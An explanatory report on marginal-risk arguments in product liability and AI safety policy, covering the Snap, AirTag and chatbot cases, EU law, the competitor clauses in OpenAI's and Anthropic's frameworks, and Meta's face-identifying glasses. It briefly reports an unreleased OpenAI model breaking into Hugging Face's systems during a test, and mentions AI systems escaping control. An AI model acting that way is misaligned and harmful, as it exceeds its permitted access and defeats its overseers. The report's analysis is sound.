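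Another law firm, Paul, Weiss (2023), expected the ruling to help companies defeat claims based only on supplying generally available, "routine services". An AI company could cite the ruling if a terrorist had used an ordinary chatbot to translate a leaflet. But the court did not hold that help stops counting when someone else would have supplied it. The relatives lost because the link between the service and the attack was too weak and because liability for aiding an attack requires knowing help. A victim who sues a company for designing its product carelessly doesn't have to prove that the company knowingly helped the attacker.

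### Snapchat's speed filter

*Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021) was a claim of that kind. On 28 May 2017, three young men aged 17 to 20 were driving in Wisconsin at up to 123 miles per hour. One passenger used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which prints the user's speed on a photo or video. Minutes later, the car hit a tree, and all three died.

The parents of two of the victims sued Snap, the app's maker. They said that Snapchat gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and that many users believed a photo taken at 100 miles per hour would earn one. They said Snap knew or should have known about this from news reports, a petition and at least three earlier accidents. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings didn't work.

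The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from claims over content their users post. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 4 May 2021. Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw wrote that the parents were suing over Snap's own design, which combined the filter with the rewards, not over anything a user had published. Section 230 still blocks many other claims. In July 2026, a judge used it to dismiss a class action over child abuse images stored in Apple's iCloud (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*).

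Snap also asked the appeals court to rule that the parents had not properly alleged causation. The court declined because the trial judge hadn't yet considered the point in the amended complaint and would probably have let the parents correct any flaw, and because nobody had settled whether Wisconsin or California law applied.

The opinion never mentions speedometers, although any ordinary car has one. An assessor who describes the feature as "shows the driver's speed" would conclude that it adds nothing to the dashboard. But the parents complained that it gave young drivers a reason to reach 100 miles per hour and a way to show their friends, which a speedometer doesn't do. The but-for question is whether these three would have driven as fast without the feature. The photo taken shortly before the crash is some evidence for the parents, as Wardlaw noted, but young men also speed when they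 aren't using Snapchat.

*The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the parents would probably lose when the case returned to the trial court. But on 31 March 2022, the trial judge refused to dismiss the case because the parents had adequately alleged that the filter's design led to the crash, according to Law360's *Carly Lemmon et al v. Snap, Inc*. Neither this ruling nor the Ninth Circuit's decided whether the filter caused the crash. Snap still had "potent defenses" to raise before any trial, according to *Does Snapchat’s Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, also on Goldman's blog.

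### The AirTag stalking cases

Apple's AirTag is a $29 tracker about the size of a quarter that people attach to their keys or bags. Other trackers were already on sale when it came out in April 2021. The 38 plaintiffs in *Hughes*, who all said someone had stalked them with an AirTag, argued that it was more accurate, easier to use and cheaper than its rivals. Any nearby Apple device can report an AirTag's position, and the plaintiffs said such a device is never more than 100 yards away in much of the United States.

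Apple had built in safeguards. An iPhone alerts its owner when an unknown AirTag is travelling with them, and the AirTag makes a noise when it has been away from its owner for a long time. The plaintiffs said that alerts originally took 72 hours and still took four to eight, that the noise was too quiet, and that sellers offered AirTags with the speaker disabled.

In March 2024, Judge Chhabria let three of the five people stalked in California go ahead with claims for negligence and defective design, and called it a "close question". Apple relied on *Modisette*, but Chhabria answered that a phone has many functions and distracts drivers only incidentally, whereas an AirTag only tracks, and the injuries came directly from that tracking. He acknowledged that tracking devices had existed for a long time, but did not accept this as a reason to excuse Apple from taking care.

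Judge Chhabria's rulings on individual plaintiffs show which baseline he used. John Kirkman's estranged wife found his new home, and he got his first alert the day after she turned up there. It then took him several days to find the AirTag, which was taped inside his car's bumper. A faster alert or a louder noise might have spared him some of this, so his claim survived. Roger Hembd heard a faint beeping during a visit from his son and found an AirTag sewn into the boy's Batman doll. Chhabria dismissed his claim, with permission to amend it, because the safeguards seemed to have roughly worked.

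A later ruling applied the same reasoning, according to Courthouse News' *Class thinned in Apple AirTag stalker suit*. The court reinstated the claim of a woman who received one alert, didn't understand it, and found the device about two months later. It removed from the suit a woman who received an alert, then found and disabled the AirTag the same day.

The plaintiffs therefore had to connect their injuries to the missing or inadequate safeguards, but they didn't have to show that stalking would have been impossible without AirTags. If they prove that connection under the design claim, Apple has to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, taking into account what a safer design would cost.

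Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action. State laws and the facts of each stalking differed. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that more than 30 people then sued separately. In their complaints, they cite internal Apple documents saying that the safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use", and they say that Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking in three years.

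Another suit followed in October over how easily someone can turn off the alerts on a victim's phone (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026).

None of these rulings decided whether the design caused anyone's injuries. Apple could still argue at trial that a particular stalker would simply have switched to a rival tracker if the AirTag's alerts had been better. That argument would probably be stronger if the stalker had already tried several devices than if they had picked up an AirTag on impulse.

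### Chatbot cases

Early suits over AI chatbots have also challenged how the products were designed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app caused the death.

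Defendants in such cases are likely to dispute causation by pointing to the victim's own actions and earlier troubles. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. In a court filing, the company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and blamed what it called his misuse of the chatbot.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

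The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on liability for defective products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. After a correction published in May 2026, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether or not the maker charges for it. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A person may therefore have a claim under the directive if a company's chatbot hurts them, but not if a hobbyist's free and open-source tool hurts them in the same way.

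Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and the EU's product-safety regulation has a similar rule. The directive lists the defences a manufacturer can use, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The list doesn't include a defence that other products were just as dangerous.

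The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
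| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI. According to the recitals (the explanatory introduction) in the Council of the European Union's published text of the directive, a claimant can show that proof would be too difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

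The directive also says that a third party's act does not reduce the company's liability if a defect in its product helped cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. If a burglar opens a smart lock through such a flaw, the lock's maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the burglar.

This applies less clearly to stalking or fraud, where the product works as designed. Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", but the recitals describe this as use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Stalking is predictable but unlawful. The directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for things people use professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A woman whose stalker found her address could claim for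 a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but probably not for the loss of privacy alone.

The directive also does not define causation, so national courts will have to decide whether a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the offender would have used another tool.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over a company's carelessness rather than a defective product. It would have let courts presume a link between the carelessness and what the AI system did. The European Commission withdrew it. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brando Benifei, an Italian member, was among those arguing for a new approach. He also discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is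 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### Liability and added harm can point in opposite directions

Liability concerns who is responsible for harm that has already happened, whereas a risk assessment estimates how much harm a decision will add, so the same facts can lead to different answers.

Suppose 1,000 stalkers use one company's photo feature in a year and 600 of them find their victims. All 1,000 would otherwise have used a rival's feature that works equally well. The diversion share is 1, so the added harm is 1,000 × (0.6 − 1 × 0.6), or zero. Yet this company's feature led stalkers to 600 victims, all of whom may have a claim if the feature was carelessly designed. If courts let each company avoid liability by arguing that the other's feature would have caused the same harm, the victims would have nobody to sue, which is the result the court avoided in *Kingston*.

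Suppose that stalkers in some city use photos to find 100 victims a year, and that the number rises to 130 after a company launches its feature. Research shows that the feature caused the whole increase, but there are no records of which tool each stalker used. For each of the 130 victims, the chance that the feature made the difference is 30 ÷ 130, or about 23%. None of them can show that the feature more likely than not made the difference, so they all lose under the ordinary test, even though the launch added 30 victims. The chance would exceed 50% only if the feature more than doubled the number of victims.

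If a company measured the harm from its feature by the legal claims it expected, it would count 600 victims in the first case and none in the second. But the feature added no harm in the first case and 30 victims in the second.

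## Deciding what to do when a competitor is less careful

Suppose a company's chatbot can find the street shown in a photo but refuses photos of private homes. A rival launches the same feature without the refusal, and some users start to leave. The company can remove the safeguard to match its rival, keep it and accept losing users, or seek a rule that binds both companies, which it can do while keeping the safeguard.

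Several AI companies partly address this question in their safety policies. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published such a policy, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors into account when judging risk. These policies mainly concern catastrophes, so they wouldn't cover the photo feature, but a company could apply the same conditions to a smaller harm.

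### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model that crosses one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards against that danger, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
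- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. The conditions rule out simply copying a careless rival, but the last one, staying more protective than the rival, gives little protection by itself. Suppose five companies each face 1,000 attempts at misuse. Four of them stop 90% of attempts and the fifth stops 50%, so 900 attempts succeed in total. If the four careful companies weaken their safeguards until they stop only 55%, they are still more protective than the fifth, but 2,300 attempts succeed. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase counts as "meaningful".

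Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, using public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose when this influences a decision, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak safeguards helped justify a release.

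The 2025 clause probably still applies. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rewrite announced that August could change the clause, though OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) doesn't mention it. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, and no replacement text seems to have appeared by early December.

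### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Williams and colleagues trace how this exception widened. Under version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay more careful than the rival.

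Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 keeps this distinction. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but says it cannot commit to following the more demanding industry-wide recommendations on its own.

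Anthropic bases its policy on a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated but nobody can get that result alone. If one developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. When the policy took effect in July, Anthropic wrote that this hadn't yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

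The introduction to the new policy describes the old one as a commitment to reach acceptable absolute risk whatever other developers did, which leaves out the exception in version 2.2. Even so, the default has changed. Anthropic used to promise a standard and reserve the right to lower it. It now promises less by default, and Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which it will do more. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress.

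| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
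| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in the situation that opened this section. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals all have highly capable models, and three of the rivals can show that theirs are safe but the fourth can't. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and one careless rival means it can't say that every competitor has strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

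Conditional promises like these can still help. If every developer promised to be careful as long as all the others were, none would need to fear being the only one to slow down. The arrangement fails if one developer refuses to join, or if the developers can't check on each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Checking what the rival has done

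A company that wants to lower a safeguard because of a rival has to establish how capable the rival's product is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own safeguard would leave total risk unchanged. Williams and colleagues think each of these is very difficult to establish, and note that company policies don't explain how to establish any of them.

A company could easily misjudge a rival's model from a press release and a few benchmark scores, since companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having settled whether the model needed them. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because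 it had underestimated what the model could do.

Product features are easier to check, because anyone can open an account and try them. The company with the photo feature could give 200 photos of homes to the rival's chatbot and count the correct addresses. But it couldn't see whether the rival later suspends suspicious accounts or reports them to the police, so it might underestimate the rival's safeguards. It would also have a commercial reason to underestimate them.

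### When lowering a safeguard adds no risk

A company can lower a safeguard against misuse without raising the total risk only if would-be offenders know of the rival's riskier product, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubted these conditions.

The photo feature shows how much each condition matters. Suppose 1,000 men try to use the careful company's chatbot to find a former partner's home, and its safeguard stops all of them. 60% would succeed with the rival's feature, or with the careful company's if it removed its safeguard.

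| What is true of the 1,000 men | Women found while the safeguard stays | Women found after its removal | Added by the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All know of the rival, and all switch | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 40% know of the rival, and all of those switch | 240 | 600 | 360 |
| 40% know of the rival, and three-quarters of those switch | 180 | 600 | 420 |
| All know of the rival and switch, but using both features raises success to 70% | 600 | 700 | 100 |

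The rival's feature is the same in every row, but it makes the safeguard pointless only in the first. In the third row, 300 of the 1,000 men switch, so the diversion share is 0.3. A company that can't estimate this share has no basis for saying that removing the safeguard would be harmless.

A well-known company should be especially cautious here, because offenders may use the product they have heard of even if a more dangerous one exists. Switching can also be harder than people in the industry expect, for instance if the rival product is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware.

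The total risk of accidents grows with the number of people exposed, whatever rivals do. Suppose a filter stops a chatbot from giving its 10 million users dangerous medical advice, and without it one user in 100,000 would be harmed each year. A rival with 5 million users has no filter, so 50 of its users are harmed each year. If the careful company removes its filter, another 100 people a year will be harmed. The rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that number, because those 100 people were using the careful company's chatbot.

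Williams and colleagues think the argument is weakest for AI systems that might escape human control. Each additional model adds to the total chance of an escape, as each of the careless biology labs did, and the danger could grow further if escaped systems helped each other.

### The race to the bottom and the five companies

Even if every company could assess its rivals perfectly, clauses of this kind could lower standards across an industry. In a *race to the bottom*, one company drops a safeguard, and the others follow to avoid losing customers. The least responsible company then sets the standard for everyone, and each time it lowers that standard, the others have a reason to follow.

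Safeguards can be expensive, which adds to the pressure. OpenAI says the new monitoring for its most capable models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival without such monitoring could spend that money on better products or lower prices. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Dropping a safeguard also carries a legal risk, because a company that adopted it knowing of the danger can hardly claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

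Standards can also fall without a race. Small increases in risk can accumulate from one release to the next, as described earlier, or across several companies that each add a little at about the same time.

Suppose five companies offer the photo feature, each adds 2 units of harm a year, and society would accept no more than 6 units a year in total. Each company's policy allows it to add up to 2.5 units, so all five launches pass, but together they add 10 units, 4 more than society would accept.

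If one company withdraws and its users don't go elsewhere, the total falls to 8, which is still too high. Every company can therefore truthfully say that withdrawing alone wouldn't bring the total under the cap. Two would have to withdraw, and neither has a reason to go first.

A shared limit reduces the total more than one company can alone, and it keeps careful companies from losing sales to less careful rivals. Suppose a regulator allows each of the five companies 1.2 units, and the safeguard that achieves this costs each company $1 million to build. A company that adopts the safeguard alone also loses $8 million in sales to the other four, so it gives up $9 million to reduce the total from 10 units to 9.2. Under the shared limit, each company spends only the $1 million, and the total falls to 6.

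However, the limit must apply to the total as well as to each company. A sixth company that also added 1.2 units would raise the total from 6 to 7.2, so the regulator would have to reduce each company's limit to 1 unit. An equal split might also be unfair if one company has ten times as many users as another. Somebody has to add up the harm from all the companies, which no single company can do from its own data.

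### Is marginal risk an excuse?

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous AI development. He argues that "everyone else is doing it" is not an acceptable reason to risk people's lives, and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks instead of treating them as a baseline. He also points out that a company can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps more often. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

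Krueger argues that only three to ten companies build the most advanced AI, so if they all contribute equally, each one's marginal risk is between a tenth and a third of the total. When the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is unacceptable.

One reply is that this arithmetic can be badly wrong when the risks are large. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever builds one first decides the outcome, and there is only a 10% chance that their AI is safe.

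| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the chance of disaster is about 89%, but any one of them leaving would reduce it by less than 3 points. Krueger accepted that simply dividing the risk among developers works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be 2.97%, and each would account for almost exactly a third of it.

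The reply corrects the arithmetic but makes marginal risk look like a worse guide to policy. Each of the three developers can count itself as the third and report a marginal risk of 2.9 points, while together they create nearly a nine in ten chance of disaster. The calculation also treats the number of developers as fixed, so it leaves out the chance that they agree to stop and the chance that an extra competitor makes the others hurry.

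Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines a similar excuse. It imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one of the 100 villagers' bowls of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. By the same reasoning, five companies whose features together do significant harm are still responsible for it, even if each reports "no significant increase."

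Derek Parfit considered a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which one person's act makes no difference. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that he would have died anyway, but he would have lived if neither had fired. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it changes nothing by itself. Courts reached a similar result in cases where two fires merged and either alone would have caused the damage.

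Parfit limited the responsible group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders would not be blamed. In the earlier example of two companies with equally good photo features, each feature has a marginal risk of zero, but both companies belong to the group. A third company that already refuses photos of homes does not.

Parfit also warned against the opposite mistake of judging an act by its share of a joint result rather than by the difference it makes. In his example, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. If you are one of the four, a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere, you should go. Your "share" of the miners would be 25, but the others will save them without you.

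Parfit's two arguments suggest that a company can use marginal risk to decide where its efforts would do the most good, but that a low marginal risk doesn't clear it of responsibility for a harm it joins others in causing.

### The case for staying in the market

A careful company that withdraws may leave its users to careless ones. This is the best argument for staying, and it is separate from the argument that the company itself adds little risk. One reply to Krueger was that people who work on advanced AI mostly justify it by the belief that their presence improves the chances of a good outcome, not by the claim that their marginal risk is small.

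The photo feature can show when this argument works. Suppose the careful company has 10 million users, who together would suffer or cause 2 units of harm a year without the safeguard and 1 unit with it. Users who move to the rival suffer or cause 2 units a year per 10 million people.

| Decision | Harm through the company's feature | Harm through the rival's feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rival, and keep all users | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
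| Keep the safeguard, and lose 20% of users | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Withdraw the feature, and all users move | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Withdraw the feature, and 40% of users move | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Withdrawing does less harm than staying with the safeguard in place, unless more than 60% of the users would move to the rival. The company therefore needs to estimate how many would move before it claims that staying protects people.

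The table gives less support to matching the rival. If the rival's feature is no more harmful than the company's own would be without the safeguard, keeping the safeguard can't do more harm than removing it, however many users leave. When 20% of users leave, matching does less harm only if the rival's feature is more than three times as harmful as the company's unprotected version. These figures assume that abusers leave at the same rate as other users. If 80% of abusers left instead, total harm with the safeguard would be 1.8 units, still below the 2 units from matching.

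Matching a less careful competitor could be justified by effects the table leaves out. A company that loses too many customers may go bankrupt, and then it can't do safety research or show that a safer product can sell. Anthropic's collective-action argument depends on such effects. They may be large, but they are much harder to measure than the harm from removing a safeguard, and a company that wants to keep selling has an incentive to overestimate them.

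The argument also requires the company to stay more careful than its rivals. If it matches them each time they lower their standards, its users gain little from its survival. Each of the five companies in the earlier example might sincerely believe it is the careful one. A company could make its claim more credible by publishing in advance which safeguards it will never drop and what evidence would persuade it to withdraw.

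### Agreeing on a common rule

Rules that apply to every company reduce the conflict between safety and commercial survival, because a careful company no longer loses customers to rivals that are legally allowed to do less. AI developers have been asking for such rules more openly. OpenAI has said that technical work inside individual labs won't be enough, and that developers need shared standards for when to slow down or stop.

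In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026: *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want labs to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026: *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

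These proposals concern the power of models, so they would do little about most product features. The photo feature could go from 50,000 users to 500 million without any change in the model's perplexity. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the details, since a limit near the level of its own best model could hold back its rivals more than itself. This is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to set the limit, rather than a reason to reject one.

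Government action has other advantages over private agreements, because competition law can restrict what rivals agree among themselves and a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the labs with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and countries to align their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them.

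A rule for a single feature can be much simpler than a limit on the power of AI. The EU's ban on nudification tools already requires general image editors to take reasonable measures to prevent nudification, whatever their competitors do. A similar rule for tools that identify where a photo was taken could require every company to refuse to locate private homes unless the user shows a legitimate need. Some stalkers would still find their victims using free tools that people had already downloaded, but companies could no longer justify dropping a safeguard because a competitor lacked it.

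## Making and revising the decision: face identification in smart glasses

Face identification in smart glasses raises most of the problems described so far. People can already identify strangers with other tools, but the feature would make it much easier, and the people it identifies wouldn't be its users. Meta has written code for such a feature but had not released the feature by early December 2026, so an assessment could still affect the decision about whether to release it.

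### From a student project to NameTag

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses to public databases and to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face online. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, describes how they found the names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses of strangers in public. They approached several of these people and confirmed the details without revealing their method. According to Endless Thread's *Dox Glasses*, a podcast episode about the project, one man had no chance to ask how they knew about him and found out a month later from a viral video.

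Meta had used face recognition on Facebook to help people tag photos, but dropped it in 2021 over privacy concerns. On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported on internal documents about Name Tag, a feature for Meta's smart glasses. According to *Meta vs. privacy*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, Meta had considered two versions. One would recognise only the wearer's contacts on Meta's services, and the other could recognise anyone with a public profile on Instagram or Facebook. Meta responded that its competitors offered this type of product and it did not.

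On 4 June, WIRED reported finding code for the feature in the Meta AI app, which owners of the glasses use on their phones. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes code in which one AI model could detect faces, another could crop them, and another could turn each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that the app could compare with faceprints stored on the phone. The app would then alert the wearer to a match. Kaspersky adds that the app would have kept unmatched faces in a folder labelled "Pending".

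EFF, an American digital rights group, confirmed that the code existed and found that it would convert every new face in view into data. Meta had not switched the feature on for customers. But a researcher connected a phone to a computer and manually added a face to the app's database, and the glasses detected that face. No one could tell from the inactive code whose faces Meta would have put in the database.

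Meta said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* that it was only exploring such features and was "not building a central face database". The next day, Meta released an update that removed nearly all the code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the company denied any connection between the update and WIRED's article. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) write in *VICTORY*, a post for EFF, that Meta wouldn't say whether the feature would come back.

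The feature may well come back. A few weeks later, WIRED revealed that Meta had licensed face recognition software from Rank One Computing, a supplier to American police and military agencies. In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was considering a narrower version, as Social Media Today reported. In October, two US senators opened an inquiry into the privacy risks of Meta's glasses in general, and Meta had until 25 November to answer, according to Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*. No reply seems to be public.

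### Who would benefit

Bosworth said that the most common request from blind people was "who's in the room with me?", meaning people they already knew. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering who they were talking to and how they had met. Bosworth also expected ordinary users to want the feature at parties. Meta has an interest in stressing these benefits, but three senators who criticised the plan also accepted, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that it might help blind people.

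An assessor should compare benefits with a baseline too. Blind people can already get some help through the same glasses from Be My Eyes, a service that connects them with sighted volunteers. The National Federation of the Blind devoted a podcast episode to the service's arrival on the glasses. A volunteer can describe a man in the doorway but can't know that he is the user's cousin. Face identification would therefore probably add something valuable, and a trial could measure how much by comparing how often blind users correctly identify people nearby with and without it.

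None of the requests Bosworth described requires the glasses to identify a stranger, so a company can't fairly cite them in favour of a version that recognises anyone with a public profile.

### Comparing the two routes

The harm to assess is a stranger identifying someone in public in order to harass them. The baseline is today's world, with the same glasses, phones and search engines but without the feature. The table compares the existing way to identify a stranger with the public-profile version of the feature, which is the version most likely to cause this harm.

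| | Photo, face search engine and public records | Public-profile version of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several minutes per person, unless the user automates the search as the students did | A few seconds |
| Cost | A phone the user already has, or glasses at about $250 to $500, plus any search fees | The glasses |
| Skill | Getting a clear photo and checking results on several websites | None |
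| Visibility to the victim | She may notice a raised phone or the recording light on the glasses | She may notice nothing |
| Coverage | People whose faces a search engine can find online | People with public profiles on Meta's services, up to the size of the database |

The times are guesses. The company could replace them with measurements by asking volunteers to walk through a shopping street and timing how long testers take to name the volunteers using each method.

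Meta's glasses have a light that shows bystanders when they are recording. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, notes that since August they have blocked recording if the wearer covers the light, though Horne mentions people who physically disable the light. A proposed Pennsylvania law would require such a light on all glasses that record, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s face-recognition code raises new concerns about smart glasses*. But a woman on a train can't tell from a recording light whether the man opposite is filming her or finding out her name. A phone app warns of nearby smart glasses by detecting their Bluetooth signals, but it gives false alarms, and few people are likely to have it.

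The students' demonstration used Meta's own glasses. If Meta argued that people could already identify strangers this way, it would be citing one of its products to excuse another. Meta's remark about competitors also needs checking. Biometric Update's *Meta trims smart glasses privacy policy ahead of possible FRT integration* reports that the face recognition company Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to supply smart glasses to the US Air Force, but it doesn't sell its technology to the public, so a harasser couldn't buy it as an alternative to Meta's.

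### Calculating the added harm

Suppose 5 million people wear glasses with the feature, and each month one in 1,000 of them tries to identify a stranger in order to harass that person. Suppose also that 80% of these attempts succeed with the feature and 40% would succeed by the existing route. The figure of 5 million is plausible, since Collins reports sales of more than 7 million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025. The other figures are untested assumptions.

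There are then 5,000 attempts a month, of which 4,000 succeed. If we count each identification as equally harmful, the formula for added harm becomes 5,000 × (0.8 − d × 0.4).

| Diversion share (d) | Identified with the feature | Would have happened anyway | Added each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

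The diversion share doesn't decide the question here. Even if all these harassers would otherwise have used a face search engine, the feature would add 2,000 identifications a month because it works twice as often as the search engine.

Some people who identify a stranger will then lose interest. If one in ten goes on to harass her, the feature adds 220 cases of harassment a month at a diversion share of 0.9, and 380 at a share of 0.1.

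### What could reverse the result

The number of wearers and the misuse rate affect how much harm the feature adds, but they can't make it reduce harm. If one wearer in 100,000 attempted misuse each month, instead of one in 1,000, the feature would add 22 to 38 identifications. That smaller number might change the decision.

Three other assumptions could bring the added harm to zero. The table changes one at a time.

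| Assumption | Value used | Value needed if d = 0.1 | Value needed if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the feature | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Success by the existing route | 0.4 | Impossible | 0.89 |
| Harm per identification by the existing route, compared with the feature | Equal | 20 times as great | 2.2 times as great |

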